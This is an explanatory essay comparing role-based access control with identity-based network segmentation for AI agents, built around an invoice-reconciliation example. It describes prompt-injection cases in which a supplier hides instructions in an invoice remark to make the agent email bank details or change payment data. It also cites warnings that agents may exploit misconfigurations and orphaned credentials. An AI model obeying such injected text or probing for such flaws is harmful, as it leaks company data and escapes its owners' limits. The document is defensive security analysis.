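# Identity-based access controls and network segmentation for AI agents, compared with role-based permissions

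## What an AI agent can reach, and what decides it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools, for example to query a database or send an email. Companies and public bodies now connect agents to databases, mail, code repositories and payment systems, and an agent can do nothing there until someone gives it access. Security engineers have spent decades deciding how much access to give employees and ordinary programs, and agents have reopened the question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance co-written with agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom,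 came out that May.

Practitioners disagree about the remedy. Some would give agents the roles they already use for staff under role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to roles and assigns the roles to people. Others would use identity-based segmentation, which opens network connections only for agents whose identity has been verified. Still others would grant access one task at a time, or monitor agents and users together and withdraw access when behaviour changes. All of these controls act at some point in the short chain of events between a user's request and its effect.

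### One tool call, from request to effect

A company might use an agent to reconcile supplier invoices. The invoice database stores each invoice with the order it bills for. The agent compares the two, notes any mismatch on the ticket for that purchase, and emails the supplier about it. It needs three permissions: to read the invoice database, update tickets, and email suppliers. It runs on a company network with 40 other machines, three of which host the database, the ticket system, and the mail server. The agent doesn't need the other 37, including one that runs payroll, which it must never reach.

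An accounts clerk asks the agent to check this week's invoices. Then:

1. The agent's runtime, the ordinary software around the model, sends the clerk's message to the model together with a description of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a few lines of text that name a tool and its arguments. Here it is a query for invoices dated since Monday.
3. The runtime attaches a credential, the secret or signed token by which a caller proves who it is or what it may do.
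4. A network connection opens from the agent's machine to the database server, if the network's rules let it.
5. The database checks whether the caller has permission to read invoices. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one kind of resource.
6. The query runs. The rows come back to the runtime, which adds them to the text that the model reads before it picks its next step.

A conventional service accepts a connection and then checks the caller's credential, whereas a network that admits callers by identity checks the credential before it opens any connection.

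The model's reply is only text until the runtime acts on it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' requests at this point. The gateway returns "allow" or "deny" before the call has any effect, and it delivers a denial as an error so that the runtime cannot mistake it for a result. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sketches an architecture for NIST in which an agent may repeat this cycle, fetching tools and data for the model several times before it answers. One sentence from the clerk can therefore set off many calls.

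### Who is acting, what it may do, what it can connect to

The chain contains three separate decisions, and people often run them together.

Identity refers to who is acting. Security engineers use the word principal for any person, program or agent that a system can recognise and grant access to. The clerk and the invoice agent are separate principals, though many companies do not treat them that way. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says people commonly give their own passwords to agents. If the clerk did that, the database log would show her name whether she or the agent ran the query. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejected the practice at a conference covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

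*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes how Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer, sorts its own agents. At one end are service accounts that do a single job and have no human identity attached. At the other end are agents that use the credentials of an employee who sits at the keyboard and answers for the outcome. Clinton sees the problem in the agents between these two, which use a person's identity in systems that person is not watching, and nobody can say afterwards who was responsible.

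API keys, bearer tokens and network addresses do not prove an agent's identity. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can send it too. A bearer token may state what its holder can do, but NIST points out that it carries no evidence that the party presenting it is the party that received it. A network address does not reliably identify an agent, because several agents can share one device and one agent can use several devices and connections at once. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) lists this difficulty first among its research problems. One stronger method is SPIFFE, an open standard older than agentic AI (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026), which gives each running program a cryptographic identity that it can prove to others.

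The agent's permissions are separate from what its tools can do. The invoice agent's mail tool can send a message to any address, but the company permits it to write only to suppliers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) shows how such a limit can be lost before it reaches the service that should enforce it. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice. The system records that permission correctly, but then issues a credential that carries only a general right to send mail. Every component works as designed, yet the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob because the credential is valid. For the invoice agent, the limit to suppliers is enforced only if some component between the model and the outside world has the list of suppliers and checks each address against it.

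The network path determines what the agent can connect to. Suppose nobody has given the invoice agent a payroll permission. If any machine on the network can contact any other, the agent's machine can still open a connection to the payroll server and reach the login. Payroll's security then depends on the software having no exploitable flaw and on nobody having left a working password in a file the agent can read. NIST warns that agents pursuing a goal may exploit vulnerabilities and pick up orphaned credentials. If the network blocks the connection, the agent cannot use either the flaw or the password to get into the payroll server.

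The network route to the invoice database has to stay open, but a rule that only allows or blocks connections cannot distinguish a read from a deletion. The permission check at the database has to do that.

Roles are one way to set permissions, and segmentation is one way to set network paths, but both require the system to know who is calling. A database cannot look up the role of an unknown caller. Identity and roles therefore work together, although the debate about agents often treats them as alternatives. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), written mostly with human users in mind, already combines them. In its design, the system checks the requester's identity and role, the device's health, and the resource's sensitivity before creating a secure session. Our imaginary company could do the same by giving the invoice agent its own identity, assigning that identity an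 invoice-reconciliation role, and using the same identity to decide which three machines the agent may contact. People still disagree about how much to rely on each control and how much effort it takes to keep each one accurate.

### Least privilege and standing access

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts least privilege, which holds that a user or program should have only the permissions its work needs. The invoice agent's job calls for three permissions, so it seems clear that it should have only those three.

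It is less obvious once the agent chooses its own way of doing the job. The agent might compare invoices one at a time inside the company. Or it might export the whole year's invoices to an outside analysis service and let that service find the mismatches. Both plans catch the errors. Every permission in the second plan is necessary to that plan, including the permission to hand supplier data to another company, so an administrator who trims the agent's permissions to fit would still approve far too much. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. In their notation, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to an acceptable quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set already granted. The agent should look for

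π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, a good enough plan that fits inside the access it already has. If the search finds none, the system can propose a specific extension for approval or settle for a more modest result.

This works only if G is sensible, and someone has to set G before the agent has made any plan. Booth and colleagues leave open the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be predictable at deployment. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives a partial answer. It recommends using an organisation's existing access rules to limit which resources an agent can reach, because agents can trigger too wide a range of actions for a complete list of allowed operations to be feasible. For the invoice agent, that would mean naming the tables and mailboxes it may use and letting it choose its own queries. This seems a reasonable compromise,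 but the agent will still be able to run queries on those tables that reconciliation doesn't require.

Standing access means permissions that remain usable whether or not the current task needs them. If the invoice agent works for one hour each Monday but keeps its permissions all week, anyone who steals its credential can use them at any time, including the 167 hours when the agent doesn't need them. Kovalsky describes a real case in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent connected to its customers' Salesforce records, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. In his account, the attackers never needed to trick the AI because the tokens were enough to get in, as they would have been for any program with the same access. Kovalsky works for Netskope, a security vendor, and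 has an interest in the problem looking large. Standing access also tends to widen as people add permissions and forget to remove them, which is called privilege creep.

### Why an agent is not an ordinary program

A conventional script for the same job would query the database, compare the amounts and send the emails in an order its programmer fixed. A reviewer could read the code and list everything the script will ever touch. According to Zhou and Zhang, the difference is that conventional systems fix in code which component calls which, and keep that logic separate from untrusted data. An agent instead chooses its next call at run time, based on text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever it has just read.

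Some of that text may be hostile. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads in its material and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a dishonest supplier could use the remarks field of an invoice to tell the agent to email the full supplier list, with bank details, to a certain address before closing the ticket. The model receives that remark with the rest of the database rows. Clinton counts anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter as untrusted. Because suppliers write invoices, the invoice agent reads untrusted material all day by that test. He also reports that injection succeeds less and less often against newer models, though the rate is not zero. Anthropic sells such models, so the admission that injection still sometimes succeeds is perhaps more credible than the reported decline.

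The injected call passes the identity, network and permission checks. The credential is genuine, the mail server is one of the three machines the agent is supposed to contact, and the agent is allowed to send mail, so the bank details leave the company. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate authority has induced it to use that authority. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that credentials establish who is connecting but not what that party will do next. A mail permission limited to known suppliers' addresses would have stopped the message, unless it was addressed to the dishonest supplier. If the remark had asked for salary figures instead, the agent's lack of payroll permission would have blocked the request, and so would a closed network path.

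This is why much official advice puts the limits outside the model. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published for NIST, sets out ten principles that, according to Biometric Update, separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. An injected instruction that changes what the agent tries should not change its permissions.

Agents can also surprise their owners with no attacker involved. Clinton describes one that Anthropic built to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in the chat system Slack, and draft documents. In November 2025 the company upgraded it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before any human had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person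 reviewed the change before it went live, and Clinton takes the episode as evidence that the controls worked. This is one company's account of its own system, but it seems fair as far as it goes. The episode also means that the agent could do more from the start than its list of permissions showed, because posting in Slack let it use whatever other people and agents there would do on request.

The invoice agent's permission to update tickets is of the same kind. If another agent acts on tickets and can open payroll, then tickets give the invoice agent a route to payroll, even though it has no payroll permission and no connection to the payroll server.

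## The case for giving agents roles

Most companies that deploy agents already control what each employee may do on a computer, usually through role-based access control (RBAC). The most conservative proposal is to add agents to the same system. Its supporters think agents get too much access because administrators put them in badly defined roles, and that companies should fix the roles rather than buy a new kind of control. Whether they are right depends partly on what RBAC includes, and the formal model includes more than many people who use roles at work would expect.

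### Users, roles and sessions

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed role-based access control as an alternative to letting users share whatever files they controlled. In a hospital or a bank, they argued, the organisation owns the records, and a doctor who may prescribe medicine should not be able to pass that ability to a nurse. An administrator therefore attaches permissions to roles such as doctor or teller, and then assigns people to those roles. The model appealed largely because it simplified administration, since a teller's duties change less often than the staff who perform them. A new teller needs one role assignment instead of a long list of separate permissions, and loses the role's permissions when the administrator removes her from it.

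Their roles contained transactions, meaning programs tied to particular data, which are narrower than the right to read or write a file. In their banking example, a teller who records deposits and a supervisor who corrects them need identical read and write access to the same files, and differ only in which program they may run. The distinction matters for agents because a role that lets an invoice agent read the invoice table with queries it writes itself gives it much more freedom than a role that lets it run only one fixed query for unmatched invoices.

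Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, supplied much of the vocabulary that the later standard took over. Their basic model has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). Two relations connect them. User assignment, UA, lists which users hold which roles, and permission assignment, PA, lists which permissions belong to which roles. A user can hold many roles, and a permission can appear in many roles. To do any work, a user opens a session and activates some or all of her roles in it. The system then allows an operation in session s only if its permission belongs to the set

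perms(s) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s)},

where roles(s), the roles active in the session, must be a subset of {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}, the roles that the user holds.

Permissions add up across the active roles, and no role takes any away. An accountant who also administers the ledger software can keep the administrator role switched off while she enters invoices, so that a mistake does less damage. In the basic model, she decides which roles to activate. That is reasonable for an accountant, but it would let an agent's language model choose among all the permissions the agent holds, and a prompt injection could steer the choice.

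Roles can also inherit permissions from one another. If the accounts manager role is senior to the accounts clerk role, managers get every clerk permission without anyone listing them again. Sandhu and colleagues treated users as human beings for simplicity, but they said the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", so giving a role to software departs little from their model.

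*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) merged earlier versions of role-based access control (RBAC) into one specification. The American National Standards Institute adopted the NIST model in 2004. By 2010, most users in enterprises of 500 or more worked under RBAC, according to an RTI International analysis that NIST cites.

### Separation of duty

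The model also supports rules about which roles one user may hold together. The usual example is payments, where a company has one person initiate a payment and another authorise it, because anyone who could do both could pay herself. The 2001 proposal defines such a rule as a pair (rs, n), meaning that no user may hold n or more roles from the set rs. For payments, rs contains the initiator and authoriser roles, and n is 2. To stop anyone from holding three of its four purchasing roles, a company would put all four in rs and set n to 3.

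That is a static rule, which the system enforces when an administrator assigns roles. A dynamic rule lets one person hold conflicting roles but stops her using them at the same time. In the proposal's example, a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor must close her own cash drawer and drop the cashier role before she can approve corrections as a supervisor. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had earlier described a finer version, in which the same person may initiate some payments and authorise others but can never authorise one she initiated. To enforce that, the system must check who initiated each payment as well as which roles she holds.

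Agents complicate separation of duties because the rules apply to each user account separately. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation fails if one person has two user identifiers. Suppose the clerk may initiate payments, and the company gives an agent its own identity and the authoriser role. If the agent does whatever the clerk asks, she can start a payment and tell the agent to approve it. The log will show two principals, neither of which has broken a rule. The company could close this gap by treating an agent and the person who instructs it as one user when it checks for conflicts, though the 2001 definitions contain no link between the two.

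### A role for the invoice agent

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on fitting agents into RBAC recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose. It advises against reusing an old service account or sharing one secret among several agents, because companies then lose track of which agent acted and cannot quickly revoke one agent's access.

An agent keeps the same identity for as long as it exists, while its access changes. Microsoft advises giving the agent a minimal baseline role, and further roles only while a particular workflow needs them. Reading and writing should be in separate roles, and actions such as deletion or export should require an extra approval. Each service the agent calls should check the role again for itself.

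For the invoice agent, the company might name the head of accounts payable as owner and set a baseline role that only lets the agent read invoices. When a comparison turns up a mismatch, the system activates a second role that lets the agent update tickets and email suppliers, then withdraws that role when the run ends. Someone who steals the agent's credential while the second role is inactive could still read invoices, but could not email suppliers without also finding a way to trigger that role.

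Microsoft tells companies to design these roles around "discrete tasks, not teams or org charts", and gives "Create a draft ticket" as an example. The founding papers instead defined a role as a job function or a job title. They predicted that roles would need little maintenance because an organisation's functions change slowly, but the tasks people give to agents may not be as stable.

Assigning a role to an agent is easy in WSO2's identity server. According to its documentation, *Access control for agents*, an administrator opens a role in the console, goes to its Agents tab, selects the agents and saves. But the sample role for a customer support agent includes access to customer databases, knowledge bases and ticket systems, which looks more like a job description than one of Microsoft's tasks.

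Microsoft's identity service, Entra, blocks agents from the most powerful directory roles, such as Global Administrator, but according to Microsoft's documentation, agents can't be given custom directory roles either. An administrator who wants a narrow role has to choose from the permitted built-in ones, which range from Directory Readers to Exchange Administrator. Access to cloud resources is easier to narrow, because an administrator can limit a role to a single resource, such as one store of secret keys.

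### Why defenders trust roles

A role check returns the same result no matter how persuasive the model's input is. Microsoft contrasts this with relying on a prompt to limit what the agent does, which it says invites prompt injection and lets the agent's work drift. This seems right, but any control outside the model has the same advantage. That advantage is a reason to choose roles over prompt instructions, but little reason to choose them over network rules or permissions granted for a single task.

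A more distinctive argument for roles is that they are easy to review. An auditor can check which agents hold a role and what it permits before anything goes wrong. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) compares this with attribute-based access control, which decides each request by rules about properties such as job, location or time of day. To find out what one user can do under such rules, an auditor may have to run a large number of them in exactly the same order as the system. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil think this can make it impossible to determine how much risk a given position carries. They concede that a set of roles can take many months to design, but it is quick to review afterwards.

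In practice the review can be harder. The 2001 proposal requires a function that lists the users in a role, but makes one that lists the role's permissions optional because many well-accepted systems did not provide it. As of April 2026, Microsoft listed as a known issue in Entra that audit logs did not distinguish agent identities from other identities, which makes it harder to check who changed what about an agent.

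Defenders also argue that companies already have a process for managing roles. A company that reviews its employees' roles every quarter can add its agents to the same list, with the same approvers. Some companies now have enough agents to make that attractive. Silverfort, an identity-security company, found that just over half of the customer environments it reviewed already used agent identities, and that around half of those ran 100 or more, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID's New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused To Take Over Any Service Principal*. Silverfort's customers are probably not typical, but any company with 100 agents needs a routine for keeping track of them.

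Defenders of roles blame bad role design for the sweeping access some agents have today. Microsoft describes teams that grant an Owner or Admin role to get a pilot moving and never revisit it, and others that let a "Reader" role widen as the agent's job grows. RBAC requires neither. But Sandhu and colleagues admitted in 1996 that a security officer can configure RBAC so that it violates least privilege, and that the model cannot prevent this. If bad design is to blame, the case for roles depends on designers usually getting them right.

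Even Microsoft, which built Entra, misjudged how far one of its roles extended. The Agent ID Administrator role is for people who manage agents' identities, but Silverfort discovered that anyone with this role could take over service principals, the identities that applications run under, including ones unrelated to agents. The person could become the owner of such an identity and then add their own credentials to it (The Hacker News, 2026). Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had patched it in all its clouds by 9 April, according to Expert Insights. Defenders of roles can take some comfort from the repair, since Microsoft protected everyone who used the role by correcting it once.

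### How many roles would agents need?

Suppose the company's accounts clerk role has 12 permissions. The invoice agent needs three of them, and the other nine include changing a supplier's bank details and initiating payments. If an administrator gives the agent the clerk role, a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to change the bank details, and the agent would have permission to do it. If the agent's role had only the three permissions it needs, the database would reject the change even if the agent followed the instruction.

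One exact role is easy to create. But another agent might follow up on late deliveries and a third might set up new suppliers, and each would need a different subset of the clerk's permissions. Twelve permissions have 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 non-empty subsets, so this one job could require at most 4,095 exact roles. Of these, 220 contain exactly three permissions. If the clerk's job gained a thirteenth permission, the limit would rise to 8,191.

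Security engineers call this problem role explosion. Kuhn and his co-authors link it especially to conditions that change, such as the time of day. A company that wants roles to reflect n yes-or-no conditions may need up to 2ⁿ roles, one for every combination, and a large organisation can end up with thousands.

Defenders reply that real work is repetitive and uses very few of the possible combinations. A count from Dresdner Bank supports them. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes a system that the bank had run since 1990, which defined each role by an official position and a job function. With 65 positions and 368 functions, the bank could have had 23,920 roles. It used about 1,300, since many combinations, such as a secretary who sat on the board, did not exist. The system had about 40,000 users, or roughly 31 for each role.

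Ene, Horne and colleagues (2008) worked in the opposite direction in *Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems*, starting from records of which users had which permissions and searching for the smallest set of roles that would reproduce those records exactly. This problem is computationally intractable in the worst case, but they found the optimum for all nine of their practical test cases. That suggests people's permissions at work fall into patterns, as the defenders say.

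Both results concern employees, and neither shows that the roles fitted the work. The bank's 1,300 roles may have contained many permissions that their holders never used. A search that reproduces existing permissions exactly will also reproduce any excess. If a company has been running its agents under their users' accounts, the search would produce roles that suit the users rather than the agents. The company could instead search the permissions its agents have used, but a few months of records might miss a permission that an agent needs only at the end of the year.

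The bank also had trouble with the workers who most resemble agents. Permanent staff lost their roles automatically when they left, because the access system updated every night from the human resources database. Consultants and temporary workers were not in that database, so the access team managed them by hand, assigned applications to them directly, and usually kept their deactivated accounts after they left. Agents are unlikely to be in a staff database either. A company that adopts roles for them will need some equivalent of hiring and dismissal, and Microsoft's named owner is a sensible place to start.

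A company can avoid role explosion while still using role-based permissions. A session combines the permissions of all its active roles, so 12 roles with one permission each can produce all 4,095 combinations. But somebody still has to pick the right combination for each task, and if the agent picks it, the company is relying on the AI model's judgement again.

Kuhn, Coyne and Weil offer a more promising compromise. They would base roles on facts that rarely change, such as a person's position, and handle changing conditions with rules that can only reduce what the role allows. In their example, a system with four stable attributes and six changing ones needs at most 16 roles and 64 rules, whereas roles alone or rules alone could require 1,024. The invoice agent's role would contain its three permissions, and separate rules would restrict its email to known suppliers and its activity to the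 Monday run. An auditor who read only the role would know the most that the agent's own permissions could ever allow. This is probably the best version of the case for roles, because it keeps review easy without requiring a role for every circumstance.

RBAC still checks each operation separately. Microsoft recommends analysing an agent's permissions in aggregate, because several reasonable roles can together allow a damaging chain of actions. RBAC does not do this by itself. Sandhu and colleagues left sequences of operations out of their model, and said that a company would need another control on top of it to make a purchase requisition go through the proper steps before becoming an order. The invoice agent's role permits it to read one supplier's prices and to email a rival supplier, and RBAC has no rule against doing one after the other.

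## The case for tying network access to the agent's identity and closing unused paths

A role takes effect only when a request reaches a service that checks the role, so on an open network payroll's safety still depends on the payroll server. Advocates of identity-based segmentation would have the company stop the request earlier by letting the agent connect only to services that list it as a permitted caller and by removing any route that nobody needs.

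Proponents of tying network access to an agent's identity and closing unused paths usually present this as an application of zero trust. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request while assuming that the network is already compromised. A request from head office gets the same checks as one from a café. Older networks checked traffic at the edge and trusted everything inside, which NIST compares to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and nobody is checked again. An attacker who got past the edge could then move from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement. Abrams (2026) points out in *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent following an injected instruction is already inside the network,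 so checks at the edge do not stop it. Abrams markets segmentation software for Akamai, but he is right on this point.

### How a program proves what it is

The scheme needs an identity that an attacker cannot simply copy out of a file. SPIFFE, the open standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities, meets that need, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. For the invoice agent, the process would go like this:

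1. An administrator registers the agent under a name, along with facts that identify its program, such as the machine it runs on, the operating-system account it uses, and a fingerprint of the program file.
2. A small SPIRE helper on that machine proves to a central server that the machine is genuine. It might use a document signed by the cloud provider, or a key held in a security chip.
3. The agent's runtime starts up and asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and compares the answer with the registered facts.
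4. If they match, the server signs a certificate that links the agent's name to a public key, and the runtime receives the matching private key. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before it expires.
5. The runtime connects to the invoice database. Each side shows its certificate and proves that it holds the private key, a procedure known as mutual TLS.
6. The database, or a proxy in front of it, looks for the agent's name on its list of permitted callers. The list starts empty, so the database refuses everyone whom an administrator has not added. Engineers call this default deny.

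Step 3 removes the old problem of a program that needs a password to fetch its other passwords and has to store the first one somewhere. NIST complains that people leave agents' keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. With SPIFFE, there is no long-lived secret to leave there. A thief can't use a stolen certificate without its private key, and can use the two together only until the certificate expires.

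The certificate identifies the runtime, so it stays valid when the model follows an injected instruction. Two agents that share one process would share one certificate. If the invoice agent writes a script and runs it under its own account, the script could obtain the same certificate, unless the administrator registered the program file as well as the account.

Agents on employees' laptops are harder to identify. Developers often run them under their own user accounts. NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and that the company will struggle to keep a central register of its agents. Running the agent in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, limits what it can access and lets the operating system distinguish it from the user.

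### Where to enforce the rule

In NIST's zero-trust design, one component decides whether to allow a connection and another enforces the decision. The company could enforce it on the agent's machine, at the service, or at the exit from the company's network, and an attacker would have to defeat something different in each case.

Zero Networks, a segmentation company, enforces rules on the machine itself through the firewalls built into Windows and Linux, according to Network World's *How Zero Networks is closing the network enforcement gap for AI agents* (2026). An administrator writes rules about labelled groups of machines, and the product translates them into rules about network addresses. It also watches traffic for a learning period, drafts rules from what it observes, and simulates their effect before enforcing them. Chief executive Benny Lakunishok argues that segmentation has to be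 this automatic because "What's difficult or what's hard you don't do." He is probably right about busy administrators, but rules learned from a month of traffic, like roles derived from past use, can miss rare needs. They may also permit an unnecessary connection that the agent happened to make that month.

Abrams says Akamai's product ties each rule to the identity of an individual process, so it can distinguish the authorised database client from an unknown program using the same port. That would stop a rogue script on the invoice agent's machine. He also calls this precision a "silver bullet" against attacks that combine two permitted tools. That seems too strong, because the approved process may be making both calls. Neither company's account includes test results.

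Another weakness of enforcement on the agent's machine is that an attacker who gains administrator rights there may be able to switch off the firewall. A rule at the receiving service would still hold. Anthropic seems to have had this sort of attacker in mind when it wrote *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), its guide for companies that deploy agents. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), Anthropic treats isolation by identity as the primary control and network segmentation as a backstop, because an attacker who reaches a network boundary will get through it if the services on the other side accept any caller. Each service should therefore accept connections only from the callers its policy names.

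Pomerium sells software that checks identity in front of services, so this emphasis suits it. Abrams cites the same guide to show that segmentation is critical, which suits Akamai. Conventional segmentation sorts machines into zones by network address and lets in any machine in the right zone, regardless of which program it is running. Pomerium and Abrams disagree less than it seems, because Akamai says its own rules follow identity, which brings them closer to what Anthropic recommends.

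A firewall is still worth having as a backstop. A service that checks certificates must process the first few messages from an unknown client before it can reject the connection, so anyone who can connect could exploit a flaw in the code that handles them. A firewall in front of the service blocks those messages before they reach it. Old systems that cannot check certificates need something in front of them anyway.

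None of this works for services outside the company. A public website does not enforce the company's list of permitted callers, so the company has to control outbound connections, usually by sending them all through a gateway. In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended strict lists of allowed destinations, with traffic routed through a monitored gateway. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though companies deploying agents can use it too. An agent can bypass the gateway if its machine has another way out, such as an internal server that forwards traffic for anyone.

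Some vendors also put controls in the runtime, before a request reaches the network. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines runtime controls with optional hardware monitoring, according to Jadhav (2026) in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*.

### "Impossible, or just tedious?"

Anthropic prefers hard barriers because it believes attacks now take less time and effort. It says frontier models have cut the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a working exploit from months to hours. Many traditional defences work by wasting an intruder's time. A person who has to find an unusual port, pass through two extra machines and wait out a limit on login attempts may well give up, but an automated attacker doesn't get impatient and can try again with almost no effort.

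Anthropic therefore proposes asking of any control, "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" (quoted in Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*). According to a personal wiki's notes on Anthropic's guide, jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, the controls that pass this test are hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens, cryptographic identities, and network paths that do not exist. The notes list rate limits, unusual ports, and codes sent by text message as failing.

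The test is useful, but some controls that pass it do not make an attack "impossible". An attacker who works in seconds can still use a stolen key with 50 minutes left. A closed path may reopen if someone edits the wrong rule, and in their October guidance the three agencies tell organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Controls that fail the test can still help. If the company limits the invoice agent to 20 emails an hour, a dishonest supplier can still extract data, but someone has longer to notice. Anthropic's milder advice, to prefer removing a capability over throttling it when in doubt, seems easier to defend than the test.

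The hosts of the podcast Practical AI (2026) note that Anthropic has a commercial stake because it sells autonomous agents to the companies it is advising. Its competitor OpenAI gives similar advice, listing identity management and zero-trust architecture among the things critical to deploying AI securely. Anthropic also admits that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds, a limitation that a seller of agents might be expected to leave out.

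### Counting what the agent can reach

The company has to find unused paths before it can close them, and a list of the agent's direct connections will miss many. Drawing the network as a graph helps. Each machine is a point, and an arrow runs from machine x to machine y if x may open a connection to y. Let Rₖ be the set of other company machines that the invoice agent can reach by following at most k arrows.

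On a flat network, where every machine can contact every other, R₁ contains all 40 machines. Segmentation removes 37 of the arrows leaving the agent's machine. The remaining three go to the invoice database, the ticket system and the mail server.

Those three may have connections of their own. Suppose the database and the mail server call nothing else inside the company, but the ticket system calls five other services. One is payroll, where it looks up each employee's manager to route tickets for approval. If those five call nothing further, R₂ contains 3 + 5 = 8 machines, including payroll. The company can remove the arrow from the ticket system to payroll, which is an example of path blocking.

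| Network | Reached directly | Reached within two steps | Can the agent reach payroll? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 | 40 | Yes, directly |
| Segmented | 3 | 8 | Yes, through the ticket system |
| Segmented, with the ticketing-to-payroll link removed | 3 | 7 | No |

The last change makes payroll unreachable, but a company that judged its progress by counting reachable machines would hardly notice it, because the total falls by only one.

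Cutting one link works only because there was a single route. If another of the five services, say a staff directory, could also call payroll, the agent would have a three-step route through the ticket system and the directory, and the company would have to cut two links. Finding the smallest set of links to remove to separate two points is a standard problem in graph theory, called the minimum cut, and computers solve it quickly even for large networks. The company marks the links it must keep, such as the agent's connection to the ticket system, and the algorithm chooses among the rest.

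Deciding which links to keep is harder. The ticket system used payroll to look up people's managers, so if the company removes that link, it has to make the information available elsewhere. The company could instead keep the link and have payroll reject only requests that began with the invoice agent, but then the ticket system must send reliable evidence of whom it is acting for.

An arrow in the graph means that a connection can open, even if the agent can't exploit it, so the graph exaggerates the danger in this respect. To get salary data through the ticket system, for example, the agent would need a ticketing feature that fetches such data on request, or a flaw that let it take over the ticketing server.

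It can also miss a dangerous route, such as the one through a second agent that reads tickets and makes payroll corrections. That agent opens the connections to both tickets and payroll, so no chain of arrows leads from the invoice agent to payroll.

To find routes like this, the company needs to draw another kind of arrow, from x to y whenever y acts on something x has written. The invoice agent's route to payroll, through the ticket and the second agent, then shows up. No firewall rule can remove that route without also stopping the second agent from reading tickets. But the company could give payroll corrections a separate queue that the invoice agent has no permission to write to. A role can express that permission in the ticket system.

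### Companies that have not finished segmenting

Many companies have never segmented their networks for employees and ordinary programs, so asking them to do it for agents may seem unrealistic. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose writer spent years on zero-trust projects in US federal agencies, estimates that most organisations are still somewhere between the first two of the four stages in CISA's zero-trust maturity model. It cites no survey, but its reasons are believable. Large organisations have old systems that cannot use modern identity services, networks that were not designed for segmentation, and departments that compete for the same budget. MeriTalk adds that agencies may already lack a complete view of who or what can access their sensitive information.

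According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide has three tiers of security, and identity-based isolation belongs to the lowest, alongside role-based permissions that deny access by default. Anthropic regards that tier as sufficient on its own only for small teams. If Resilient Cyber is right, many large organisations have not achieved for their staff what Anthropic treats as the minimum for agents.

A company does not have to segment everything before it deploys its first agent, though. It could start by restricting only the invoice agent's machine and leaving the rest of the network flat, which would immediately reduce R₁ from 40 to 3. But R₂ would remain at 40 because the ticket system could still contact every other machine, and so could an attacker who used the agent to take over the ticket system.

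Next, the company could restrict which systems may call payroll. If payroll accepted connections only from the human resources system, an attacker who had taken over the ticket system would have to take over the human resources system too. The company would then have written new rules for two of the 41 machines. This seems a reasonable place to start, and it makes the objection much weaker for a company with a few agents and a few systems it most needs to protect. This approach helps less with agents that employees install on their own laptops, because the laptops also need whatever connections their owners use.

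### One permitted address, many resources

A network rule allows the agent to connect to a destination, which may hold a lot of different data. The invoice database server might also hold next year's salary budget. The rule treats the server as one machine, and the agent has a legitimate reason to connect to it.

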